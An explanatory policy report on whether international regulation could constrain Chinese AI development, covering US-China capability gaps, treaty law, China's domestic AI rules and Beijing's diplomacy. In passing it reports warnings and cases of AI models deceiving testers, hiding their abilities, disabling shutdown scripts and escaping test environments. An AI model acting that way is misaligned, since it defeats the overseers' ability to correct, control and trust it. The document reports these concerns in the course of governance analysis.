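# Could international regulation constrain Chinese AI development? The problem of governing the likeliest leaders

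## Who leads AI development, and why are the leaders hard to regulate?

As of December 2026, companies in the United States and China do most of the work of building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These two states are also the best placed to reject or break an international rule. Whether international regulation could constrain Chinese AI development therefore depends partly on whether it would also constrain American companies, since neither government has much reason to accept limits that leave the other's companies free.

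### The leading developers

The leading American AI developers are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Meta, Amazon and SpaceX also train large models.

China has more companies near the top, and the lead among them changes hands. In October 2026 the start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with three trillion parameters. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), it overtook models from DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi. Z.ai makes the GLM models. ByteDance, which created TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts Doubao's audience at 345 million people a month. Alibaba is another large investor, and Huawei is the biggest Chinese designer of AI chips.

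The best models on the two lists can be very close in ability. Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 on its index of general ability on launch day. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58.

The two groups release their models differently, though. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their best models but keep the weights, the trained parameters that make a model work, to themselves. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Open-weight models are harder to regulate. A government can order a company to shut down a service, but nobody can recall a file that users have already copied, and those users can strip out its safeguards. Partly for this reason, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI)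 tracks how far open-weight models trail closed ones. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the gap gives advance notice of when frontier capabilities will be available without a closed developer's protections.

### How far behind is China?

Open-weight models are about three months behind closed models on the most recent general measure, which comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Raschka scored an open-weight model on an index that puts old and new models on one scale, then found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on December 3, 2026, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading model that day, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

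A lag of this kind describes the past, so Moonshot may need more or less than 93 days to reach 368. The lag also grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, or 52 days if counted to October 23, when the company began selling access. A quoted lag of "three months" is probably better understood as a number that moves between two and four. Earlier releases roughly fit that range. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, and Kimi K3 was 95.

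Raschka also compared open models with closed ones, which differs from comparing China with the United States. The two comparisons coincide only because the best open-weight model is Chinese. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag looks longer in cybersecurity. On October 16, a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, the research group Epoch AI published Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI's own tests, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, showed a similar lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Mythos 5, a model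 from June, at attacking three simulated networks, and concluded that the gap had broadly held.

The lag varies by skill. Epoch AI has found an average lag of four months on its general index since January 2026, but its *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

Comparisons by country tend to show a larger gap. In testimony to a House committee, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. That average includes years when Chinese developers were weaker, or at least less practised. But in November 2026, Dan Wang still gave American laboratories a lead of six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a Hoover Institution publication.

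These figures exclude unreleased models because outsiders can't test them. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an American company waits four months to release a finished model and a Chinese company waits one, the public lag understates the American lead by three months, as much as Raschka's whole figure. Nobody outside the companies, and perhaps the two governments, knows whether the public figures understate or overstate the American lead.

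The gap in computing power, or compute, is much wider than the gap in scores. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. That ratio matches Wang's estimate of roughly seven to one; a year earlier, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* had put it at ten to one. The gap between individual sites can be even wider. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye used satellite images to estimate that Huawei's flagship AI data centre, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. They attribute Huawei's lag in chips to American export controls.

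Spending follows the same pattern. Brookings compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

Chinese totals call for some caution. Everlyn and colleagues, whose firm sells data of this kind, count over 24 gigawatts of electrical capacity in Chinese data centres and 56 in American ones, a little more than twice as much. Electrical capacity is a poor guide to the quality of the chips inside. They also report that published estimates of the Chinese figure differ by a factor of fifteen.

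### How international law binds a state

No legislature makes law for states. A state becomes bound by a treaty only by consenting to it, usually by signing and then ratifying the text. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that is not a party unless that state consents. Article 35 requires this consent to be express and in writing. China joined the Convention in 1997. The United States signed it in 1970 and has never ratified it, although American officials accept many of its rules as customary law.

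Customary international law is the other main source of obligation, and it can bind states that have signed no treaty. It forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice looked in particular at the practice of states whose interests a rule specially affects. For a rule on frontier AI, those states would be the United States and China, so a custom would be very unlikely to form if both opposed it.

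No world police force can make a state honour its obligations. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. Both AI leaders have resisted international rulings against them. In 1986 the court found that the United States had acted unlawfully against Nicaragua. The United States had already walked out of the proceedings, and it then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. In 2016 an arbitral tribunal ruled for the Philippines against China over the South China Sea, under a convention to which China is a party. China had refused to take part and declared the award void.

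The UN Security Council is the nearest thing to a world enforcer. Its decisions can bind every UN member, even without that member's consent, and it can impose sanctions or authorise force. It came close to legislating in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws keeping weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of non-state groups. But such a decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China. The UN Charter lets a permanent member veto enforcement measures aimed at itself.

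An ordinary arms-control treaty would bind companies only indirectly, by obliging China to regulate Moonshot and the United States to regulate Anthropic. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, international inspectors can enter a private chemical plant because the country's government joined the treaty and made its companies comply. If a government doesn't enforce the treaty, other states can complain to that government or act against the company where it does business on their territory, but they have no authority over what it does at home.

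### Why the leaders are hard to regulate

Put together, these facts give the central problem, which has three parts.

The countries that lead AI development can lawfully refuse to join a treaty regulating it, and large powers face few consequences for refusing. About 160 states belong to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, but the United States and China do not, so the ban does not bind them.

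Leading states can also join an agreement and cheat. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme behind a nominally civilian organisation. The treaty had no inspections. Whether an AI agreement would fare better depends on what its parties could observe of each other's data centres.

Rules that other states make may not reach the leaders. If 82 percent of recent AI compute is in the United States and China, a treaty that every other country joined would cover the remaining 18 percent, part of which American and Chinese companies use. Other states can set terms for products sold in their own markets, which gives them leverage over a company that wants their customers. But this does little about a model that a developer trains in Inner Mongolia or Tennessee and uses only in-house.

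### What "constrain" can mean

People who argue over whether China could be constrained often have different things in mind. At least four need separating.

*Slowing* development means making new capabilities arrive later than they otherwise would. An agreed pause or a waiting period between model generations would do this. A chip shortage can also do it without any agreement.

To *cap* development is to forbid models or training runs above a certain size. Developers measure a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. An Nvidia H100, the chip commonly used as the unit of AI compute, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in real training, so 100,000 H100s perform about 10²⁶ in a month. A treaty could set the cap at a number like this. Developers could still go as fast as they liked below the cap, and better methods would let them get more out of the same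 FLOP each year.

A rule can instead *require safety measures*, such as testing for dangerous abilities before release, protecting model weights from theft, or reporting accidents promptly. These measures take time and money, but they don't have to limit how capable a model becomes.

Finally, states can *limit particular uses*. They might ban the use of AI in nuclear launch decisions or mass surveillance without restricting the underlying models.

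A government may accept one kind of AI regulation and reject another, so its position on one is weak evidence of its position on the others. For example, a state can regulate everything a chatbot produces for the public without limiting how large a model its companies train.

The most familiar objection to limits on speed and scale in American debate is that restraint at home hands the lead to China. On this view, one cautious rule could use up a lead of three or even nine months, and China may move ahead if American companies are held back for half a year while Chinese ones carry on. The objection gains force whenever a strong Chinese model appears. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 drew praise in Silicon Valley for matching a leading Claude model at agentic work, while the Trump administration was still debating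 how best to release Anthropic's newest models given concerns about safety and national security. Proponents of the argument usually add that the lead matters for safety because the country in front will shape how others use the technology. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the outcome, makes a related argument that the chance to lock in an American lead may not last, though it proposes tighter control of chips and of the copying of American models. Astral Codex Ten flatly rejects the objection to limits.

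## What rules does China already impose on its own AI developers?

A treaty on AI would bind Moonshot or Alibaba only through Chinese law. China already has many rules for AI companies, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) enforces most of them. The CAC is the national internet regulator and also the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. It decides which chatbots the Chinese public may use and what those chatbots may say, but it has almost no formal power over how large or dangerous a model a company trains.

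### The rules in order

The earliest binding rules cover recommendation algorithms, the software that picks what users see in a news or video feed. The CAC and three other bodies issued them on December 31, 2021, effective March 1, 2022. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traces them to a Party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance, whose apps let algorithms choose the news. The rules require platforms to uphold "mainstream value orientations", but also protect delivery workers from algorithmic scheduling and let users turn off recommendations.

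They also created the algorithm registry. A company whose algorithm could sway public opinion must tell the CAC which datasets it used for training and how it deploys the algorithm, and must submit a security self-assessment. The CAC then publishes a shortened version of the filing. The later rules on deepfakes and chatbots both reuse this registry.

The CAC finalised the deepfake rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they took effect on January 10, 2023. They cover what Chinese law calls "deep synthesis", a term Tencent helped popularise because it sounded milder than "deepfake". Companies that offer tools for generating or altering text, voices, images or video must register users under their real names, label output that might mislead the public, and file with the registry.

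ChatGPT prompted a new draft regulation in April 2023 that would have required training data and output to be "true and accurate", a standard that Sheehan thought chatbots might never meet. The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect on August 15, 2023 and was much softer, requiring companies to take steps to improve accuracy but not to guarantee it. Output must still reflect "core socialist values", training data must come from lawful sources, and a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. The Measures exempt a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.

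A technical standard, TC260-003, sets numerical thresholds for these vague duties. The national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) published it in February 2024. According to *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026), a developer must sample 4,000 items from any body of training data and blacklist the source if more than 5 percent of them (200 items) contain "illegal and negative" information.

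The standard also covers output. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions and puts a random 1,000 of them to the model, which must answer 90 percent acceptably. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of another set that it should answer, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything. TC260-003 is formally guidance, as is the national standard that took over most of its content in November 2025. But officials judge applications against it, so companies treat it as compulsory.

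Labelling rules followed on September 1, 2025. AI-generated text, images, audio and video must now carry visible or embedded identifiers.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, ranks above all of these rules because the national legislature passed it, but its AI clause puts no new binding duties on developers. The clause provides for state support for research, computing power and training data, along with better ethics rules and risk monitoring. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, treated the clause as a signal of policy attention.

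The newest binding rules of this kind cover humanlike AI services, which simulate a personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Five agencies issued them on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) details companies' duties. Companies may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors. They must contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user seems suicidal, and remind dependent users every two hours how long they have been talking. The rules don't apply to work assistants, customer service bots or scientific research. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the final text dropped or weakened several of the draft's requirements but strengthened its protections for children.

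### From a training run to a public release

A start-up in Hangzhou could begin training a new general-purpose chatbot without a licence, and none of the rules above would require it to tell the CAC how much compute it was using. The data rules would apply, but the company would check its own data, and officials would see the results only when it wanted to launch the chatbot. If it kept the model in-house, officials might never see the results.

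The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has its best chance to stop a model just before launch, when its developer must submit a security assessment. The CAC's provincial office reviews the assessment and consults Beijing. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang calls this a licensing requirement and says China was the first country to impose one.

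Accounts differ on whether developers must go to the regulator before or after launch because China has two procedures. Qi's *AI in Chains* describes a duty to file the algorithm within ten days of launch, as the 2022 rules require. Public chatbots must also pass a separate CAC review before they launch. Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until August 31.

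App stores must also verify that a developer has completed the assessment and filing before they list its companion app. The CAC can order stores to remove apps they already carry. Apple removed more than a hundred ChatGPT-like apps from its Chinese store in the summer of 2023.

After launch, officials can summon the company's head, order changes, block new registrations or close the service. Fines under the humanlike-AI rules stop at 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. A developer that can afford a frontier training run would hardly notice such a fine, so losing access to the Chinese market would be a much stronger deterrent.

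The Interim Measures regulate services to the Chinese public, which may not include open model weights posted on a foreign website. Officials could still press the developer to remove them, but copies would stay in circulation. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists the inability to repair every copy as a weakness of open models. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" for open-weight models, with controls that vary by risk.

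In a draft from October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would apply when a developer deploys a model containing restricted technology abroad, but not when foreign customers use a model running in China over the internet. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban outright the export of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data. The draft would limit what developers can do with their models, but its declared purpose is to keep valuable technology in China, so it would do nothing about a dangerous model that stays there.

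### What covers dangerous capabilities?

The security assessment was designed to catch politically unacceptable answers on topics such as Taiwan and Tiananmen. A chatbot can give the approved answers and still be good at breaking into hospital networks. China relies mainly on guidance and company promises to address such dangerous capabilities, which are the focus of most proposals for an international agreement.

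The main guidance is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published every September since 2024 under the CAC's direction. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described version 2.0 as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risk. That version covers the spread of open-source models and the possibility of humans losing control of AI.

Version 3.0, from September 14, 2026, is blunter, warning that models may deceive the people testing them, hide their abilities and refuse instructions. It describes reported cases in which models disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, or broke out of test environments and entered real systems. The preface describes self-improving AI as a trend already visible and raises the question of whether humans will be able to control its speed and direction. These concerns are similar to those of worried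 researchers in Britain or California. The document also names innovation and development as the first priority and lists other countries' export controls among the safety risks.

None of the framework is mandatory, but regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, made both points in a television interview that appears in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). TC260-003 had no legal force either, yet it became the test that every public chatbot has to pass. The framework's guidelines for research and development could also become binding in practice if the CAC wanted them to. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, counted more than thirty measures in the safety guidelines of version 2.0, including ways for developers to roll a model back to an earlier version.

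In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, also signed voluntary safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models before release, protect data and be more open about their safety practices. The commitments include no penalty for breaking them and no capability level at which a company must stop.

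Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It covers help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, and sets two thresholds for each danger. If a model crosses the "yellow line", its developer should strengthen safeguards and tighten control over who can use it. At the "red line", the developer should suspend deployment, development or both. This is the nearest thing in China to a written rule for halting a training run, but it is voluntary, and a company that adopted it would judge its own model.

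Safety practice in China has changed a little in 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* has reported that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, that Moonshot restricted Kimi's use for cyber offence, and that ByteDance created a safety department. In September the CAC flagged loss of control and AI's role in biological risks. A year earlier, according to *AI Safety in China*, a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Risk scores in Concordia AI's monitoring of frontier models had risen severalfold by August 2026, so risks may be growing faster than companies are adding safeguards.

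Two government texts from the spring of 2026 come closer to regulating AI research and development itself. Binding ethics review rules from March 20 cover AI activities that may pose ethical risks. Organisations that carry out such activities must set up ethics committees to review them, and some high-risk projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need review by outside experts. On May 8 the CAC and two other agencies issued a policy on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* notes that earlier regulation had centred on generative AI, filing, content and data.

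The state regulates developers' data, content, labelling and public launches, and in some cases requires ethics review. It does not cap the FLOP used in a training run or require a licence to start one. If China agreed to such a limit, it would have to write a new domestic rule, and it isn't obvious which agency would enforce it. Sheehan suggested in 2023 that the CAC's leading position could weaken as regulation moved beyond online content, and that the Ministry of Science and Technology might gain influence if regulation turned towards underlying research. A comprehensive AI law could settle which agency is responsible, but in the autumn of 2026 such a law still existed only as drafts by groups of scholars.

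China's existing registry would still help. Developers already describe their training data to the government before they launch a product, and a new rule could require them to report the size of the training run on the same form. Sheehan describes the registry as a structure that later regulations can reuse.

### Do the rules hold developers back?

Zhang thinks the rules do more to build the industry than to protect the public. She draws on the legal scholar Richard McAdams, who holds that a law can change behaviour without anyone enforcing it, because people learn from it what the government wants and what others are likely to do. She argues that ministries, local governments and investors learned from the Interim Measures that Beijing wanted a generative AI industry, and that the Measures helped them coordinate data and computing power to support it.

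The Chinese state also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, which gives it little reason to be strict with them. Zhang adds that American export restrictions and the economic slump that began in early 2023 gave it even less reason. She expects leniency to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones and to raise the risk of accidents later.

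Qi argued the opposite in late 2023. In Qi's view, censoring training data narrows what a model can learn and makes it less useful. Filing, assessments and certifying the workers who label data all take time that start-ups, unlike large companies, can't spare. And because providers must report users who break the law with their chatbots, nervous users may go to foreign services.

Both could cite the events of 2023. Baidu's wait of more than five months and the removal of apps from Apple's store are good evidence that the rules delayed products. But in February of that year the authorities also told Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT off their platforms. That order removed the strongest foreign competitor from the market, so dissatisfied users lost much of the choice Qi expected them to have.

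Later events favour Zhang, because the predicted stall did not happen. Moonshot and DeepSeek were both founded in 2023, so they are the sort of company that should have suffered most, yet they now make some of the best open-weight models in the world. Nobody can say how good Moonshot's Kimi would be if the company had never had to filter its data.

Zhang's claim that the public gets little protection has held up less well. The ban on selling virtual girlfriends to minors protects consumers, and the CAC also punishes abuses that hurt ordinary people. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that officials in one campaign removed 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign's targets included impersonation of real people, false information and material harmful to minors. These figures come from the state news agency's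 report on a government campaign, and the amount of content removed is weak evidence of how much harm was prevented.

The punishments fell mostly on accounts and on websites that host other people's AI agents. Xinhua's report describes the big chatbot makers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, as companies that tightened their reviews. However, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC also sanctioned two ByteDance apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for breaking the labelling rules.

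These cases all concerned what a service showed its users or whether it had permission to operate. None involved the CAC stopping a training run or holding back a model because it was too capable. They are weak evidence about whether Beijing could impose such limits, because it hasn't tried. The CAC can punish companies severely when the leadership cares about an issue. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York against the regulator's wishes, the CAC ordered app stores to remove its app. A year later it fined Didi 8 billion yuan, roughly $1.2 billion. A Chinese AI company that openly defied a limit the leadership wanted would probably not survive long.

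### Central orders and local practice

Quiet evasion is a bigger worry than open defiance, because the central government writes the rules but provincial and city governments do much of the enforcing, and they have their own reasons to want AI companies to grow. A successful developer brings investment, tax revenue and prestige, which help an official's career. Lawfare describes Chinese cities competing to attract AI developers with subsidies, and Beijing's city government giving out vouchers for compute. Enforcement already varies by location. In the 2026 campaign, Beijing officials had platforms upgrade their content-review systems, while Shanghai's regulators pushed for internal audits.

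For years China's local governments reported their own air quality to the national government, which used the figures to judge them. Between 2012 and 2014 the environment ministry introduced monitors that sent it readings automatically. Reported levels of coarse particles rose by about a third as soon as the monitors were switched on, although the air had not suddenly become dirtier.

Automatic monitors did not end the cheating. In Linfen, a coal city in Shanxi province, the head of the environmental bureau had staff and hired helpers block the sensors at national monitoring stations or spray them with water. They did this about a hundred times in the year to March 2018. Companies cheated too. In March 2021 the environment minister arrived unannounced at four steel mills in Tangshan, which were supposed to be cutting production during a smog alert, and found that they had not done so and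 had falsified their records. Courts later sentenced 47 people.

Beijing did clean up much of the country's air in the same decade, largely by sending central inspection teams that bypassed local officials. Frontier AI would be easier to inspect in one respect, because Beijing would need to watch perhaps a dozen developers and their largest data centres rather than many thousands of factories. But an oversized training run wouldn't prompt complaints from people nearby, as smoke from a steel mill does, and the only authority able to notice it may be the city that paid for the compute.

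## Would Beijing accept international limits on AI?

A treaty limit on training runs would require a new Chinese rule, which only the leadership could order. Chinese leaders have called for global AI governance since 2023, and in 2026 Xi Jinping began warning publicly about AI escaping human control. But none of China's main proposals would cap or slow its own frontier development. Beijing would probably accept safety requirements that applied equally to American companies. It is much less clear that Beijing would accept a limit on scale or speed, partly because the United States has shown little interest in one.

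### What China has proposed

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a day after Washington tightened its controls on chip exports. In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs demanded "equal rights to develop and use AI" for all countries, whatever their size or political system. It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and the disruption of the supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase Beijing uses for the chip controls.

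On safety, the ministry wanted AI systems to be tested according to their level of risk, and wanted people to be able to review, monitor and trace them. It asked developers to always keep AI under human control. It also supported talks at the UN about an international institution to govern AI, but didn't suggest what powers the institution should have.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China issued at that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, has thirteen points. Most are about spreading AI: more data, more computing power, cleaner energy for data centres, and training and infrastructure for poorer countries. The second point encourages "bold experimentation". The tenth, on safety, calls for timely risk assessments, emergency plans and shared information about threats. Another point suggests that countries recognise each other's safety assessments, which would be useful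 groundwork for a treaty. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* judged the safety proposals detailed but their implementation unclear.

Xi first attended the Shanghai conference in person in July 2026. In the *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he put openness and growth first and safety second. He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and later for measures to "forestall loss of control". He also objected to "overstretching the national security concept", another complaint about American restrictions. His concrete pledges were all about access, including 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and an AI weather-warning system for thirty states. The Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) summarises a government plan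 from the same day, which covers data, computing power, open-source development and applications. Twenty-nine countries had just founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

Two months later Beijing had to respond to an actual proposal to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to advance their models' capabilities more slowly, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. The foreign ministry's first reaction is in the title of Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The same spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, was milder the next day. He wanted countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards" against AI getting out of control and said that no country or company could solve the problem alone, according to Xinhua's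 *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He does not say in either report whether China would slow down too.

Xi repeated the phrase about human control at the White House on September 24. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasts him with Donald Trump, who has long opposed guardrails and had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Xi returned to the theme of growth in November, when the passage on innovation in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the 33rd APEC* (2026) called AI an engine of growth and encouraged its "broad application".

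### Would any of this bind Chinese companies?

China's proposals support two of the four kinds of constraint under debate, safety measures and limits on particular uses. The 2023 initiative opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs, and calls on major powers to be prudent with military AI. Neither the initiative nor the 2025 plan sets a ceiling on FLOP, requires a waiting period between models, or provides for inspectors or penalties. Moonshot could train a model ten times the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro while following all thirteen points of the 2025 plan, several of which would help it do so.

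The demand for human control is a possible exception. Taken literally, it would forbid companies from building a model that nobody could reliably control, which might rule out superintelligence. But someone would have to define control, test for it and have the authority to stop developers who fail, and China has proposed none of that.

China also risks little by preferring the UN. General Assembly resolutions on AI aren't binding, developing countries that welcome Chinese technology have most of the votes there, and China has a veto in the Security Council. A reciprocal limit would have to come from talks with Washington, which Beijing has not ruled out. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) quotes Guo calling the UN the "main channel" while promising to keep up an intergovernmental AI dialogue with the United States.

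### The case that Beijing is worried enough to accept limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants an international halt to the race to build superintelligence, takes the most hopeful view. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements from Chinese leaders and scientists as evidence that China wants to coordinate. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would bring a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. In 2023 China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

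These are striking things for officials to say, but MIRI picked only the encouraging ones, and none is an offer.

The change in Xi's language is better evidence. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* collects expert comments on his July speech. In it, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) says the speech contains Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group points out that safety used to come at the bottom of leaders' speeches. Lu thinks Chinese officials saw dangerous models as a distant problem when Chinese models were weak, and now take more interest because those models are near the frontier.

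Neither Arcesati nor Lu treats the speech as proof that Beijing would accept international limits. Arcesati explains that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. It isn't clear that the leadership worries about the same failures as foreign safety researchers. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

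Some Chinese scientists have gone much further than their government. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. In April 2026 he told a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough.

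Yao also helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023, with Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under its red lines, no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
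- take actions that unduly increase its own power
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

The signatories wanted governments to register training runs above a threshold of compute or capability. Countries would have to pass an international audit of their AI rules to keep access to global markets. These measures would constrain Moonshot and ByteDance far more than anything Beijing has proposed. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from Venice later that year, added that an international body could commit to verification methods, with penalties for non-compliance.

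The fifth meeting, in London in 2026, focused on a more immediate danger. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports the signatories' warning that, within a year, people with very little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities.

These scientists have connections in Beijing. Yao helps lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, along with Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. The Carnegie Endowment found their claim of government support credible but the exact relationship unclear. Zheng Nanning, an AI expert who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, warned in July 2025 that self-improving AI could escape control, according to the *World AI Conference Recap*.

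Access to officials doesn't guarantee influence over policy. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' own account of the Beijing meeting, describes senior Chinese officials as enthusiastic about the statement. More than two years later, China still doesn't require companies to register training runs by size, although it could do so without waiting for any other country.

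Chinese policy scholars who write for foreign readers tend to ask for less. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) suggests emergency contact points, a joint working group on testing and a voluntary list of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, also concedes that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for its talks with Washington. Dong Ting's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* proposes that Chinese and foreign scientists develop independent checks that don't expose model weights or trade secrets, which is closer to what a binding agreement would need.

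### The case that Beijing wants influence and chips

Wong and Fedasiuk think China uses AI diplomacy mainly to win markets and standing. They report that Chinese authorities filed 505 proposals with the two main international standards bodies in 2025, many of them on AI and internet technology, and that Chinese companies have invested in or contracted for over $22 billion of digital infrastructure in 106 countries since 2017.

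Wong and Fedasiuk argue that a government that buys its data centre from Huawei and takes advice from Chinese consultants may copy Chinese rules on training data as well. Chinese models would already comply, but an American company would have to build a separate version for that country, censor its answers or leave, as Google left China's search market in 2010. They concede that the large number of standards proposals may partly reflect a push for quantity. The $22 billion also includes telephone networks and surveillance systems, so it measures China's general presence more than the spread of its AI rules.

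Open-weight models could increase this influence. In the same DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls their popularity a rare chance to make the world dependent on Chinese technology. A treaty that restricted open weights would take that chance away.

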